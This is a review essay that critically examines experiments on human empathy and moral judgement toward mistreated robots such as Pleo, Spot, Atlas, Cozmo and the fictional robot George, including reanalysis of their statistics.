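Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues (2012), in *An Experimental Study on Emotional Reactions Towards a Robot*, showed people two videos of Pleo, a small robot shaped like a baby dinosaur. In one video a person treats Pleo kindly, and in the other a person tortures it. According to Scientific American's *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots*, there were forty viewers, and Pleo purrs and babbles in the kind video and cries and chokes in the cruel one. Viewers were more physiologically aroused during the torture video, and afterwards they reported more negative feelings, fewer positive ones, and concern for the robot. Viewers who had spent ten minutes with Pleo beforehand reacted no differently from those who had never seen it.

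Every viewer saw both videos, so differences between people can't explain the result. But the videos differed in sound as well as treatment, and the unpleasant noises of crying and choking could raise the arousal of someone who doesn't care about Pleo. The noises don't explain viewers' expressions of concern as easily. *Facing Social Robots*, a German thesis, compared three mistreated robots and found the most pity for Pleo, less for the human-like Reeti and least for a Roomba vacuum cleaner. Emotionally expressive robots also drew stronger reactions than unexpressive ones. Pleo's imitation of pain may therefore explain much of what its viewers felt, whereas Spot and Atlas don't cry out when someone kicks or shoves them.

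The same group then put 14 people in a brain scanner and showed them someone treating a human, the robot or an inanimate object either affectionately or violently. The press account *Humans feel empathy for robots* reports that affection toward the human and toward the robot produced similar activity in limbic structures, which are brain regions involved in emotion, but that violence did not. *A neurocognitive investigation of the impact of socializing with a robot* (Cross, Riddoch and colleagues, 2019) reports that the right putamen, another region linked to emotion, responded more when the victim was human. The sample is too small to say much about the size of that difference. Scans are also a poor guide to what a person feels because, as Cross and colleagues point out, regions that researchers associate with empathy for pain also respond to many other striking events.

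Suzuki, Galli and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring empathy for human and robot hand pain using electroencephalography*, recorded scalp electrical activity in 15 adults as they looked at pictures of human and robot hands, some in painful situations, such as a knife cutting a finger. The later part of a brain wave called the P3 was larger for painful pictures of both kinds of hand, but the earlier part was larger for painful pictures only when the hand was human. Suzuki and colleagues conclude that empathy for robots starts out weaker. However, their direct test of whether the two kinds of hand differed in this way did not reach statistical significance, so the evidence for this is weak. The similar later response is also only modest evidence of empathy, since a knife cutting a finger may simply hold people's attention.

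### A cat, a phone and two famous robots

The Pleo experiments used a robot that few people would see in a viral video, whereas *What do humans feel with mistreated humans, animals, robots, and objects?* (Mattiassi, Sarrica and colleagues, 2021) used Boston Dynamics footage. In the study, 163 students at the University of Udine watched seven two-second clips. A man pushes another man or Atlas, a foot shoves a cat, Spot, a small wheeled robot or a Rubik's cube, and a hand throws a smartphone. After each clip, the students rated what they imagined the victim felt on nine-point scales from unhappy to happy and from relaxed to activated.

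| Victim | Unhappy (1) to happy (9) | Relaxed (1) to activated (9) |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 3.13 | 5.72 |
| Human | 4.23 | 4.22 |
| Spot | 4.39 | 3.74 |
| Atlas | 4.66 | 3.37 |
| Smartphone | 5.21 | 2.56 |
| Rubik's cube | 5.31 | 2.73 |
| Wheeled robot | 5.31 | 2.57 |

The students rated the phone, the cube and the wheeled robot at roughly 5 on the first scale, which is neutral. Mattiassi and colleagues conclude that the students attributed clearly negative feelings only to the two living victims. But on that scale the two walking robots, Spot and Atlas, scored closer to the man than to the phone, and their difference from the man was not statistically significant. The robots' shape clearly affected the ratings.

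The students' own arousal was also higher than the arousal they imagined in the victim, averaging 4.64 against 3.53 across the clips. This suggests that viewers can be upset by a clip without believing that anything in it is upset, which fits the earlier distinction between sympathy and empathy. In a companion paper from 2019, the same group reported that the students felt sorriest for the cat, more than for the man.

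Women averaged 2.84 and men 2.09 on a six-point scale of how sorry they felt for Spot, both below the midpoint. Both averages were under 1.5 for the wheeled robot. Students who used a Roomba felt a little sorrier for the wheeled robot than those who didn't (2.0 against 1.34), but the researchers tested many familiar gadgets, so one or two such links could turn up by chance.

The ranking of the victims is less certain than it appears in the table because the clips show different acts. A shove between two men may look like horseplay, while a kick to a cat's side doesn't. Mattiassi and colleagues acknowledge that they should have matched the actions.

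### Anger on behalf of three robots

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, used the research platform Prolific to recruit older and more varied viewers, 201 adults with an average age of 44. Each watched one of three 35-second internet videos. In the first, a person tears the legs off a spider-like robot one by one. In the second, people kick and push a two-legged robot until it falls. In the third, people hit, shove and taunt a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree.

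Viewers of the two-legged robot and the humanoid reported similar anger (4.19 and 4.12), and viewers of the spider reported less (3.04). The gap between the spider and either of the others was about 0.6 standard deviations. The type of robot explained about 8% of the variation in anger, a medium effect by convention. The pattern for guilt was similar but weaker, with robot type explaining 3% of the variation. Software also counted brief expressions of anger in webcam recordings of the viewers' faces, and found an average of 0.42 per viewer for the two-legged robot, 0.06 for the humanoid and 0.01 for the spider. An average of 0.42 means that at most 42% of the two-legged robot's viewers showed any such expression.

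Yang and colleagues attribute these differences to how human the robots look. That may be right, but the videos also differ in what the people do. Pulling the legs off a spider robot looks like a durability test, and some viewers took it that way. One was "watching to see if the robot adapted to having shorter legs". People who laugh as they knock over a robot struggling to stand look like bullies. The experiment can't separate the effect of the robots' appearance from the effect of how people treated them.

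It also lacks a group that watched the same robots without the abuse. The anger scores therefore show which video angered people most, but not how much anger the abuse caused or whether the abuse changed how much mind viewers attribute to robots.

The written answers give a better idea of what viewers were angry about. *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) analyses answers from what appear to be the same 201 people, since the ages and numbers of men and women are identical. It uses a questionnaire on moral outlook to split the viewers into a more progressive and a more traditional half. Outlook made no detectable difference to anger. Among traditional viewers of the two more human-like robots, many criticised the attackers' character. One asked, "If you bully a machine, would you bully a child?" Another wrote that the treatment "seemed cruel, although it is still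 a machine, without feelings". About 40% of this group supported some legal protection for robots.

The 2025 analysis calls the Unitree robot humanoid when describing the method, but a four-legged, animal-like machine when discussing the written answers. The 2026 paper identifies it as the G1, which is humanoid. The 2025 claim that the robot provoked a special kind of empathy, like that felt for animals, is therefore doubtful, although some viewers did compare it to a mistreated pet.

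### Is it as wrong as abusing a person?

Most of these experiments show that people react to a harmed robot, but not how that reaction compares with their reaction to a harmed human. Comparing the two requires footage in which a robot and a human receive exactly the same treatment. In June 2019 the video studio Corridor Digital unintentionally provided such footage with a parody in which engineers torment the robot Atlas until it turns on them. An actor in a tracksuit performed the robot's movements and the studio then replaced him with a computer-generated robot, so the same abuse exists in one version with a human and another with a robot.

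Bartneck and Keijsers (2020), in *The morality of abusing a robot*, cut both versions into 14 clips of abuse, ranging from insults such as "You are completely useless!" to gunfire. They randomly assigned online participants to watch either the human or the robot being abused. After each clip, participants rated the behaviour on a seven-point scale, where 1 means "forbidden", 2 "unacceptable", 3 "frowned upon" and 4 "discretionary". Ratings averaged 2.40 for abuse of the human and 2.53 for abuse of the robot. The difference was not statistically detectable, and Bartneck and Keijsers conclude that participants considered the two equally immoral.

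That conclusion is too strong. The difference has a d of about 0.2, and with 127 participants the experiment had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting an effect that small. The researchers had also excluded 39 of the 166 people they recruited, mostly because they found the clips unrealistic. With everyone included, participants rated abuse of the robot slightly more acceptable than abuse of the human (2.61 against 2.41, a d of about 0.28), though the difference fell just short of significance. Of the people who doubted the footage, 23 had seen the human version and 11 the robot version. Some of the remaining participants may also have suspected that nobody was really shooting at the man in the tracksuit, which would make his treatment look milder and shrink the gap. The safest reading is that people condemn both, and that if they condemn abuse of a robot less, the difference is modest.

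In the last two clips the victim fights back, pulling the hockey stick out of the bully's hands, then hitting and kicking. Participants saw this response as more abusive from the robot than from the human, although the movements were identical. They rated it 2.99 for the robot and 3.74 for the human, where lower means more abusive, a medium difference (d of about 0.54). Bartneck and Keijsers suggest that people may grant robots protection from harm but no right to defend themselves. They compare this with an earlier study in which children met a talkative humanoid that an adult then shut in a closet. Slightly more than half of the 15-year-olds thought it wrong to hurt the robot that way, but fewer than one in ten objected to owning and selling it. Bartneck and Keijsers also suggest that people may find a robot that hits people frightening, as in many films.

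### Ordered to hurt a robot

In his earlier experiments, which ran from 2005, Christoph Bartneck asked participants to do the harm themselves. *Exploring the abuse of robots* (Bartneck and Hu, 2008) describes two of them. The first copies Stanley Milgram's obedience studies, in which an experimenter told participants to give a learner increasingly strong electric shocks. The participants didn't know that the learner was an actor and the shocks were fake.

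In Bartneck's version, the learner was a robot with an expressive face, moving arms and a synthetic voice. Twenty students and employees of the Eindhoven University of Technology taught it word pairs and raised the voltage by 15 volts after each mistake. As the voltage rose, the robot shook its arms harder, begged them to stop and said, "My circuits cannot handle the voltage." When a participant wanted to quit, the experimenter urged them to continue up to three times. All twenty went to the maximum of 450 volts, compared with 40% of participants in the version of Milgram's study that Bartneck and Hu copied.

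They report that participants showed compassion for the robot but always continued when the experimenter urged them to. They conclude that people have fewer concerns about abusing robots than about abusing humans. That difference is unsurprising, but its size is uncertain because the human figures come from Milgram's own work decades earlier, with other participants in another country. The experimenter had also said that the robot had a new learning algorithm sensitive to electricity, so participants could have seen shocks as the normal way to train it. Since everyone reached the top of the scale, the experiment can't show how far they would have gone. In a similar study by Mel Slater and colleagues, 17 of 20 participants gave a virtual character the highest shock, which is not reliably different from the 20 of 20 in the robot experiment.

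For their second experiment, Bartneck and Hu chose a harsher act. They gave 25 design students a flashlight and a Crawling Microbug, a cheap toy robot that moves toward light. The researchers had adjusted some of the robots to follow the light badly. After three minutes, a computer announced that the robot had not evolved enough intelligence. The experimenter then gave the student a hammer and told them to kill the robot so that it could not pass on its genes to the next generation.

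Every robot ended up damaged, and 17 of the 25 lost at least one piece. Students hit the badly performing robot about three times as often as the good one, a barely significant difference (p = 0.045) between groups of 11 and 14. Bartneck and Hu interpret this difference as a sign that people hesitate more to destroy a robot that seems intelligent, but they concede that the number of blows is an ambiguous measure. A student might strike one heavy blow as a mercy killing, or many light ones to do as little damage as possible. The best measure would have been how long students hesitated, but a camera fault lost the sound for two-thirds of the sessions.

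The surviving evidence is anecdotal. Students said "I didn't like to kill the poor boy" and "This is inhumane!", and almost all those on the usable recordings giggled or laughed while they hammered. Bartneck and Hu compare this with Milgram's participants, some of whom laughed under the strain of hurting someone. The comparison matters for staged mistreatment because viewers often take an attacker's laughter as a sign of enjoyment. Twelve years later, Bartneck and Keijsers were more sceptical, writing that the hammer study may have measured obedience instead of abuse.

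In *Empathic Concern and the Effect of Stories in Human-Robot Interaction* (2015), Kate Darling, Palash Nandy and Cynthia Breazeal asked people to strike a small, simple robot, which they sometimes introduced with a story about its life. People who scored high on empathic concern, a tendency to feel for others in trouble, hesitated longer, and this link was stronger when the robot had a story. The story therefore appears to affect mainly people already inclined to care, which may partly explain why people grieved so much for hitchBOT, whose travels the public had followed.

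### When the robot objects

In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants...*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) let 85 people choose whether to switch off a robot or leave it on after a session with it. The robot had behaved socially with some participants and in a functional, machine-like way with others. In two of the four conditions it objected to being switched off, and in the other two it stayed silent.

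People were more likely to leave the robot on if it objected. They also took about three times as long to decide, and 13 left it on, according to the World Economic Forum (2018). If the groups were about equal in size, around 43 people heard the objection, so roughly 30 of them still switched the robot off. Those who had met the functional robot hesitated longest when it objected. The researchers suggest that the emotional outburst surprised them because nothing earlier had prepared them for it. People can hesitate out of surprise without feeling much pity, and some of the 13 may simply have done what the robot asked, as people do with polite requests.

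Marieke Wieringa, who led the experiments on Dr Richardson's scalpel, also had people shake a robot that either made pitiful noises and showed other signs of pain or stayed quiet. heise's *Study* quotes her saying that when a robot can pretend to feel pain, "people feel more guilty if they treat the robot badly". Guilt is closer to a moral response than arousal is, because it involves judging one's own act. But unlike the person shaking the robot, a viewer at home has done nothing to feel guilty about.

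### Bystanders who pick the robot up

A viewer in the same room can intervene in the abuse. Tan, Vázquez and colleagues (2018), in *Inducing Bystander Interventions During Robot Abuse with Social Mechanisms*, staged such abuse with Cozmo, a palm-sized toy robot. Forty-eight people each tested a Braille-learning app beside an actor posing as a second participant. The actor kept getting answers wrong and blamed Cozmo. While the experimenter was out of the room, he insulted the robot, shook it and finally knocked it over.

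Of the 48 participants, 45 set the robot upright. Thirty-eight did so in front of the actor, after about seven seconds on average, and seven waited until he had left. Twenty-seven made a discouraging remark, often a casual one such as asking him why he was angry. Nobody told him outright to stop, and the closest anyone came was saying "You probably shouldn't do that."

The reasons participants gave for righting the robot make the figure of 45 less impressive. Feeling bad for it was the most common reason, with 18 responses, but 14 responses were about wanting it to work, ten were about helping the experiment along and nine were about not breaking it. One participant explained, "I don't have robot repair money." Six people wanted things orderly. Tan and colleagues had no comparison group in which Cozmo fell over by accident, so the study can't show how many people would have picked up any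 toppled toy. Nineteen of those who righted the robot didn't think of this as intervening.

Cozmo's reaction to abuse affected participants' feelings but had no detectable effect on helping. In some sessions it went dark for 15 seconds after each insult or blow, in others it acted sad and then angry, and in the rest it ignored the abuse. Participants reported more distress when it shut down than when it protested (5.71 against 4.46 on a seven-point scale), and several found the protesting robot annoying. Tan and colleagues suggest that an angry robot looks able to defend itself. The robot that fought back in the Corridor Digital clips also lost people's approval, so robots that look helpless seem to get more sympathy.

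Those who didn't intervene felt it wasn't their place to tell someone how to treat an object, or held back because they didn't know the man. One person feared "being judged for caring about the robot". These reasons would apply equally to strangers watching a streamer. People may therefore stay silent during robot abuse despite some concern, or pick up the robot and appear more concerned than they are.

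### Why the results conflict

Set side by side, the experiments seem to disagree about whether robots matter less to people than humans do:

| Study | What participants did | Who judged the human victim? | Result for the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross and colleagues | Rated how strong a victim's pain or pleasure looked, from 0 to 5 | The same people | Lower (2.6 against 3.9) |
| Mattiassi and colleagues | Rated what the victim felt | The same people | Spot and Atlas between the man and the objects |
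| Bartneck and Keijsers | Rated how acceptable the abuse was | A separate group | No detectable difference |
| Bartneck and Hu | Gave electric shocks | Milgram's participants | Much less restraint |

The results may differ because the studies asked different questions. The first two asked about the victim's feelings, and most people think a machine has few or none. Bartneck and Keijsers asked about the act, which people can condemn for reasons unrelated to the victim, as Yang and colleagues' viewers did in their written answers. Participants who condemned the abuse of the robot and the human equally therefore didn't necessarily give them equal moral status.

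Ratings may also depend on whether people see both a human and a robot suffer. People who see both in the same session will notice the contrast and probably rate the two differently. People who see only the robot have no human to compare it with, so by "unacceptable" they may mean unacceptable treatment of a machine. Researchers could check this by showing the two Corridor Digital versions to the same people. If those viewers rated the abuse of the robot as clearly milder, the equal ratings in the 2020 experiment would be largely due to its design.

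A simpler explanation for why people felt distressed but still obeyed is that it is easier to report feeling bad than to refuse an experimenter. Milgram's participants also protested but carried on. Pressure seems to be part of the reason, because some people spared the robot in Horstmann and colleagues' experiment, where they were free to choose. But the two experiments differ in other ways. Some people refused to switch a robot off, whereas people told to hit one with a hammer obeyed, even though switching a robot off does no damage and one might expect people to mind it less.

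The obedience studies are also of limited use for understanding audiences, because viewers of something like an IShowSpeed stream are not ordered to do anything. The relevant finding is the discomfort that participants reported while they obeyed, but the evidence for it is mainly remarks and laughter. Studies in which people watch a robot being abused fit better, and they mostly find mild distress that depends heavily on how the robot looks and sounds.

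### More than one sitting

People see clips of staged mistreatment over months or years. None of these experiments assigned some people to watch many clips and others few, as a test of desensitisation would require. Yang and colleagues (2026) list repeated exposure to robots among the questions for future research.

The experiment by Cross and colleagues comes closest, but the participants' repeated contact with the robot was friendly. Twenty-six students at Bangor University lay in a brain scanner and watched eight videos in which either a woman or a Cozmo robot seemed to receive painful or pleasant electrical stimulation. The students then took a Cozmo home for five days, played with it for an average of 192 minutes in total, and went back into the scanner.

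The researchers looked for repetition suppression, the tendency of a brain region to respond less when it processes the same thing twice. If seeing a woman in pain and then a robot in pain weakened the response in regions associated with empathy, this would suggest the brain handles the two alike. Cross and colleagues expected more suppression after the students had spent five days with the robot, but found no increase. The students didn't feel closer to Cozmo either. They rated how much they felt it overlapped with themselves at 3 out of 7 both times. Leaving out the six who had played for less than two hours didn't change the scan results.

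A null result from 26 people doesn't rule out a modest effect, and the study had no control group without a robot. The result agrees with the Pleo study, where ten minutes of acquaintance changed nothing. Much longer contact may have an effect. Cross and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a small robot spent five months in a classroom of toddlers, who came to touch it and look after it much as they did one another.

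The scanning sessions also provide some incidental evidence on repetition. Each session had 240 ten-second showings, so a student saw each of the eight videos about thirty times. The researchers found no reliable change from one session to the next in how painful or pleasant the videos looked. This is weak evidence against desensitisation because the students gave their first ratings only after the first 240 showings, when any early drop would already have happened. They also rated how much pain the victim seemed to be in, which can stay the same while a viewer's own discomfort fades.

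### Who took part and what they were asked

Most of the samples are small, and many of the participants were students at Udine, Eindhoven and Bangor. The Pleo work had 40 viewers and then 14, and Suzuki and colleagues had 15. Newer brain studies are not much larger. Chin, Haring and colleagues (2026) measured 39 adults in *Empathy-related individual differences in brain responses to robot and human pain*. Significant results from samples of this size tend to overstate the effect. The online experiments, with 127 and 201 participants, are more reliable, but each relies on a handful of videos.

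Some procedures also suggested to participants what they should feel. Mattiassi and colleagues asked students how sorry they felt for the "victim" of each action, so even a thrown phone was called a victim before the student had answered. Such hints can produce demand effects, in which participants give the answer that the situation seems to demand. In Tan and colleagues' study, three people said they had held back for the sake of the experiment, and one of them had begun to suspect the actor. Bodily responses such as arousal are harder to fake, but measuring them doesn't show whether a participant felt pity or was reacting to a horrible noise.

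Nearly all the studies measured outcomes in the same session as the abuse, often in the same minute. Cross and colleagues brought people back after five days, but to test the effects of play. It is therefore unknown whether viewers who felt angry on behalf of the Unitree robot still think about it days later. A follow-up would be inexpensive, since Yang and colleagues recruited their viewers through an online platform and could invite them to answer the same questions a week later.

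## Randomised comparisons of harmed and unharmed robots

Several teams have made the comparison that Yang and colleagues left out, between a harmed robot and an unharmed one. They randomly assigned people to one or the other, then asked both groups the same questions. Random assignment spreads more and less sympathetic people roughly evenly across the groups, so any difference in average answers too large to be chance can be attributed to what the groups saw or read.

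These randomised experiments are the best evidence on whether harm changes how much mind people see in a machine. But they isolate the effect of harm only if the harmed and unharmed versions are otherwise the same. In most of them, the unharmed robot is also treated kindly or does something more impressive, so the comparison can't separate the effect of harm from the effect of these differences.

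### Ann, George and a corpse

Ward, Olsen and Wegner reported the original experiments in *The Harm-Made Mind*, and most of them used short stories. One was about Ann, a patient in a persistent vegetative state. Live Science's *Don't Hurt That Robot! How Morality Muddles Perception of a Mind* describes the darker version, in which a nurse unplugs Ann's food supply every night, hoping that she will starve. A relative named in Ann's will has promised the nurse money. In the other version, the nurse simply does the job. Readers rated how aware Ann was and how able she was to act and to feel pain. Those who had read the darker version credited her with more mind.

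A second story concerned George, a complex social robot that could make several thousand movements and could detect and show emotions such as happiness, surprise and fear. In one version, George's caretaker, Dr Richardson, envies the robot's creator and regularly stabs George's sensors with a scalpel. Readers of this version thought George more conscious than did readers of a version in which George was not harmed. Harm to a corpse had a similar effect. Accidental harm did not have this effect, which is what dyadic morality predicts. Ward and colleagues also found that readers thought the harmed victim more able to feel pain, and that this led them to credit it with more agency and experience in general.

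In the fifth experiment, by contrast, participants attributed less mind to conscious victims who were harmed. The Association for Psychological Science's press release, *People Attribute Minds to Robots, Corpses That Are Targets of Harm*, omits this result and describes participants as "consistently" attributing more mind to targets of deliberate harm. Ward and colleagues explained the reversal as dehumanisation of victims who plainly have minds. In *Seeing the mind of robots*, Küster and Swiderska (2020) mention that the limits of the rating scales may also have played a part. People rate a corpse near the bottom of a mind scale, where ratings have little room to fall, and a healthy adult near the top, where they have little room to rise. This may partly explain why harm raised ratings for mindless victims and lowered them for conscious ones.

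The smallest effect that Ward and colleagues reported in the original experiments was d = 0.38, between small and medium. Later experiments have mostly found smaller effects.

### A burn, a taser and a flower

In *Avatars in Pain*, Swiderska and Küster (2018) replaced the stories with pictures of computer-generated faces, some human-like and some robotic, with or without a wound. Participants rated the wounded faces as having more mind, though the effects were much smaller than in the 2013 experiments.

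Two years later the same pair tried to separate the effect of an injury from that of the intention behind it. Each of 253 people saw one of eight images. The face in it was human or robotic, was burned down one side or unburned, and had either a taser pointed at it or a flower held out to it. Every face had a neutral expression. Participants rated burned faces higher for pain (partial eta squared 0.04) and for mind (0.03), both small effects.

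The human faces account for most of the effect on mind ratings. The burn raised the human face's average mind rating from 4.1 to 4.9 on a seven-point scale, and the robot's from 2.1 to 2.35. The robot's pain rating rose more than its mind rating, by about half a point, to 2.6. Küster and Swiderska found no statistically detectable difference in the burn's effect between human and robot faces, but their sample was too small to rule one out.

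The results for those human faces also seem to conflict with the 2013 reversal, in which people attributed less mind to conscious victims who were harmed. Here, viewers attributed more mind to the burned human face than to the unharmed one. The contradiction isn't clear-cut, because viewers gave even the unharmed face only a middling mind rating and may not have regarded a computer-generated portrait as a conscious person.

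People attributed about as much mind to a face when someone threatened it with a taser as when someone offered it a flower. Confusion doesn't explain the result, because 27 of 28 people in a follow-up understood the two gestures as hostile and friendly. One possible reason is that few people minded the threat when the target was a robot. On a scale from 1 (definitely wrong) to 7 (definitely right), they rated pointing a taser at the robot 3.63, close to neutral, and pointing it at the human 2.29. Another possible reason is that the images don't show who caused the burn, so viewers have no wrongdoer to connect with the injury.

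The pictures suggest that visible damage can raise a robot's ratings even without a wrongdoer. This is hard to reconcile with the dyadic account, which requires one. A fighting robot with its head knocked off might therefore gain more than Atlas, which gets up from the floor unmarked, but nobody has compared the two.

### George again, with more readers

Wieringa and colleagues repeated the George experiment twice, with enough people to detect weaker effects. They preregistered both experiments, publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data so that they couldn't pick a flattering analysis afterwards. Based on the smallest effect from 2013, they needed 294 readers. The two experiments had 429 and 677, all recruited online.

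They suspected that the original George had been unusually easy to feel for, because he was described as having "surprising emotional capabilities". Half of their participants therefore read about that George, and the other half read about a George described as having no emotional abilities. Within each half, some read about the scalpel and others read about Richardson re-oiling George's circuits.

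They also changed the plot for the 677-person experiment. In the original, Richardson attacks George out of envy of the robot's creator, so a reader could easily see the creator as the real victim. In the new version, Richardson is the creator, has grown bored with the robot's upkeep, and knows that he is harming it.

Readers rated how far they agreed that George could feel pain, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

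| Experiment | Emotional George, scalpel | Emotional George, oil | Unemotional George, scalpel | Unemotional George, oil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 429 readers | 2.95 | 2.61 | 2.09 | 1.84 |
| 677 readers | 2.73 | 2.14 | 1.57 | 1.34 |

The scalpel raised the rating in all four comparisons, by 0.23 to 0.59 points, with a partial eta squared of 0.01 in the smaller experiment and 0.02 in the larger. Every average stayed well below the midpoint of 4, so readers on the whole still rejected the idea that George could feel pain. Telling readers that George had emotional abilities had a much larger effect (partial eta squared of 0.08 and 0.14).

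The smaller experiment also provides weaker evidence than the paper suggests. Wieringa and colleagues report Bayes factors, which measure how much better one model predicts the data than another, and call the evidence "decisive". But they compare a model containing both harm and emotions with a model containing neither, and emotions account for most of the improvement. Dividing their figures shows what harm adds to a model that already includes emotions. The data from the 677 readers are about 85 times as likely if harm matters as if it doesn't. For the 429 readers in the smaller experiment, the ratio is about 2, which is close to no evidence.

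Readers did not hesitate to condemn Richardson. On a scale where 1 is extremely wrong, they rated the stabbing 2.33 and 2.72, and the oiling 5.14 and 5.15. Whether the robot was stabbed or oiled explained about half the variation in these ratings. According to dyadic morality, seeing a wrong leads people to look for a victim. Here a very large difference in perceived wrongness produced only a tiny difference in perceived pain. People seem able to condemn an attack on a robot while thinking that it caused little pain.

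Wieringa and colleagues found no good evidence that the emotional George explains the larger effects in 2013. Harm raised its pain ratings more than the other George's in both experiments, but the gap was small enough to be chance, and in the 677-person experiment the data were about four times as likely under a model without it. It is still unclear why the effects were larger in 2013. The re-oiled George is also not a neutral comparison, and Wieringa and colleagues recommend that future experiments include a condition in which nobody does anything to the robot.

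### The sums behind "both anthropomorphized and dehumanized"

Readers also rated George on other capacities, such as feeling fear and making plans, and the average of these ratings gives an overall mind rating. The harmed George gained on this kind of measure in 2013 but not in the newer experiments. The paper's title nevertheless describes harmed robots as both anthropomorphized and dehumanized, because a mediation analysis divided the near-zero overall result into a gain and a loss.

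Mediation analysis estimates how much of an effect runs through an intermediate step, here the pain rating. In the 429-person experiment, harm raised the pain rating by about 0.3 points. Among readers in the same condition, each extra point of perceived pain went with a mind rating roughly 0.43 points higher. Multiplying the two gives 0.13, the part of the effect that runs through pain. The direct effect, which compares harmed and unharmed Georges among readers who gave the same pain rating, was negative.

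| Experiment | Through perceived pain | Direct | Total | 95% confidence interval for the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 429 readers | +0.13 | −0.18 | −0.05 | −0.25 to 0.15 |
| 677 readers | +0.20 | −0.21 | −0.01 | −0.17 to 0.15 |

Statisticians call this suppression: two effects with opposite signs offset each other, so neither is visible in the total. Wieringa and colleagues attribute the positive effect to the harm-made mind and suggest dehumanisation, among other explanations, for the negative one. When they analysed experience and agency separately, harm again raised both indirectly through pain, but its direct effect was negative, at −0.19 and −0.22 for experience and −0.15 and −0.19 for agency. Only the figures for experience were statistically significant, and Wieringa and colleagues conclude that harm mainly lowers experience. However, the figures for experience and agency are so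 similar that the data hardly support a contrast between the two.

The total matters most for public opinion, and it is fairly precise. In the 677-person experiment, the upper limit of the confidence interval is 0.15 points, about a seventh of a standard deviation. Reading about deliberate cruelty to a robot probably increases the mind people see in it overall by less than that, if at all.

An average near zero could still hide opposite changes in different readers. In the 677-person experiment, the mind rating of the emotional George fell by 0.19 when Richardson stabbed him, while that of the unemotional George rose by 0.17. This is a smaller version of the 2013 pattern, with a loss for the victim who seemed to have more of a mind to begin with and a gain for the one who seemed to have less. The mediation model can't show it, because it assumes that harm affects both Georges equally. By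 a rough calculation from the published averages, the difference between the two changes is a little over twice its standard error, so it would just pass the usual test of significance. But the corresponding changes among the 429 readers were −0.06 and zero, so the pattern is only a hint worth testing.

### Why the split may not be real

Wieringa and colleagues assigned the harm at random, so the total effect is a sound causal estimate. They couldn't assign the pain ratings, which readers chose themselves, and readers who give high ratings for pain tend to give high ratings for fear, pleasure and everything else. The link between pain and mind that the analysis relies on therefore reflects both the influence of one belief on the other and the tendency of the same people to hold both.

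A made-up example shows how this can produce a negative direct effect where none exists. Suppose that 100 sceptics would rate George 1 for pain and 2 for mind, and 100 believers would rate him 2 for pain and 3 for mind. The scalpel moves half of the sceptics from 1 to 2 on pain but changes nobody's mind rating, so its total effect on mind is zero. Holding pain constant at 2 means comparing only the readers who gave that rating. Without the scalpel, these are the 100 believers, and their average for mind is 3. With the scalpel, they are the 100 believers and 50 sceptics, and the average is 2.67. The scalpel appears to have led people to deny George a mind, even though no reader's mind rating changed.

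The same example would produce a positive effect through pain, because perceived pain rose and people who perceive more pain also tend to perceive more mind. So a small rise in perceived pain, combined with differences in how readily people attribute pain and mind to robots in general, is enough to produce the pattern in Wieringa and colleagues' data. Dehumanisation may still have occurred, but the negative figure is weak evidence for it. Researchers could test for it better by randomly assigning beliefs about pain, for example by telling some readers that George has damage sensors and others that he has none.

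The damage to George's sensors could also lower experience ratings, for reasons unrelated to excusing cruelty. In the story, Richardson regularly twists a scalpel in the sensors, which may well leave George less able to sense things. Wieringa and colleagues mention this detail as a reason why George's emotional abilities may have made little difference to the effect of harm.

### Real clips of Spot and Atlas

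Wieringa and colleagues described George only in words, which they call the main limitation of their work. Küster and colleagues instead used the kind of footage that millions of people have watched. They showed each of 160 people one of five YouTube clips, between 46 seconds and 2 minutes 41 seconds long. Two clips showed the Boston Dynamics robots Spot and Atlas demonstrating their abilities, two showed a person hitting or obstructing them, and one showed a Roomba vacuum cleaner. The questions about harm concerned only the four Spot and Atlas clips, which about 129 people watched, roughly 32 per clip.

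The researchers expected people to rate the abused robots higher for pain, experience, agency and consciousness. Harm had no detectable effect on these ratings taken together. Average pain ratings were near the bottom of the seven-point scale, at 1.75 for Spot and 1.50 for Atlas, and seeing someone mistreat the robot didn't change them.

The only effect of harm on perceived mind was that, contrary to expectations, viewers thought Spot less conscious when a person was mistreating it. There was no reliable change for Atlas.

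Küster and colleagues measured moral patiency by asking whether the robot deserved compassion, fairness and protection from harm. Viewers who saw Atlas abused rated it higher on this measure than viewers who saw it undisturbed, but harm made no difference to the ratings of Spot. Viewers also judged the treatment of Atlas somewhat more wrong than the treatment of Spot (3.13 against 3.91, where 1 is definitely wrong), though the difference fell just short of significance once the researchers adjusted for viewers' gender.

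So people became more willing to protect Atlas without seeing it as any more conscious. Küster and colleagues take this as tentative support for Coeckelbergh and Gunkel's relational view of moral status. The finding is interesting as psychology because it means an experiment that measures only mind perception could miss a real change in moral concern. But the question itself may have contributed to the result. Someone who has just watched a man knock Atlas about with a hockey stick has a reason to agree that it deserves "protection from harm", while someone who has just watched it demonstrate its abilities has no threat in mind.

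The clips also differ in ways other than the harm. In the undisturbed clip, Spot opens a door, which Küster and colleagues regard as a strong cue to a mind because few people expect it of a dog-shaped robot. In the mistreatment clip, a person gets in Spot's way. Spot's lower consciousness rating in that clip could therefore mean that viewers denied it a mind because someone was abusing it, or that the door-opening impressed them more. Telling these explanations apart would require footage of the same feat with and without the interference.

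The size of the effects is another reason for caution. With about 32 viewers per clip, the averages for two clips have to differ by about half a standard deviation to be significantly different, so an effect usually has to be overestimated to reach significance. Judging from the reported p-values, the gaps for Spot's consciousness and Atlas's patiency are about 0.7 and 0.8 standard deviations. Effects of that size are hard to believe when harm produced effects of only 0.2 to 0.3 in the much larger George experiments.

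### Hopes and fears about AI

Küster and colleagues also asked their viewers about artificial intelligence in general, and the answers differed depending on which video, a couple of minutes long, they had watched. On a seven-point scale of hopes for AI, such as easier work, better health and new forms of transport, viewers of the Spot clips averaged 5.49, viewers of the Atlas clips 5.31 and viewers of the Roomba clip 4.85. On single questions, the Spot and Atlas viewers were more hopeful about transport and entertainment and more worried about AI displacing human jobs. They also associated robots with more discomfort, averaging 4.64 for Spot and 4.22 for Atlas on a nine-point scale, against 3.13 for the Roomba.

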